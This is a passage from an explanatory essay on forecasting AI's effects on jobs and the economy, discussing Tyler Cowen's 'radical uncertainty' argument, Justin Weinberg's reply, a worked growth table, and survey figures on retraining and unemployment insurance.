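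The fourth step suggests what will still hold people back. Somebody has to check the draft and take responsibility if it is wrong, and clients may want to deal with a person they trust. If AI becomes reliable enough to need no checking, experienced staff will be in the same position as the juniors.

These guesses also suggest precautions that would be easy to reverse. A planning office can start counting the letters it receives now, so it will notice an increase. A profession can keep some training posts, at the cost of a few salaries. If it cut them and later needed the people they would have trained, it might have to wait ten years.

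### Does radical uncertainty justify doing nothing?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should accept "radical uncertainty" about where AI is leading and stop pretending to know, according to Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*. He thinks people today have never lived through "moving history", his term for a period when a technology transforms society, and that most cannot truly imagine doing so. He regards nearly all confident reactions to AI, hopeful or gloomy, as ways of coping. He compares AI's effects to those of fire and the printing press, which nobody could have predicted, and asks what kind of civilisation would turn away from more intelligence.

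The history of indirect effects supports much of this. But Justin Weinberg, the philosopher who runs Daily Nous, replies that Cowen makes a bold prediction himself when he claims that AI will probably upset most existing arrangements, and that uncertainty does not make speculation pointless. Weinberg cites a 1950 Popular Mechanics article about the year 2000 that predicted video calls and more use of plastics but assumed that a housewife would do the shopping and cleaning. A reader objected that Weinberg was too generous to the article, which also had her washing plastic dishes down the drain and cleaning waterproof furniture with a hose.

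Cowen himself expects large effects, but other people may use the same uncertainty as a reason to plan for small ones. This does not follow, because expecting little to change is also a forecast. Wise found that past predictions of continuity were no more accurate than predictions of change. Uncertainty can even raise the average size of an effect. In the world of rapid progress, the economists in the Karger survey gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7% a year. Suppose an economy of size 100 grows for 25 years:

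| What people know about growth | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|
| It will certainly be 4% a year | 267 |
| It is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year | 128 or 543, an average of 336 |

The average growth rate is the same in both rows, but the average outcome is a quarter larger in the second. However, uncertainty alone is not evidence that AI will transform the economy. People were also unsure about hydrogen fuel cells. The reasons to expect large effects are the range of work AI can do and how fast it is improving.

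Some policies are useful across a wide range of outcomes. Unemployment insurance costs more only if people lose their jobs, and it does not require officials to predict which jobs will go. Retraining needs more foresight, since people have to train for particular jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The programme shortened their unemployment by almost four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000. Those workers had other jobs to move into, which people might not have if AI could do nearly everything.

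In the survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. They estimated that in the rapid scenario it would keep about 2.8 million more Americans in the labour force in 2030, but gave the government only a 10% chance of adopting it.
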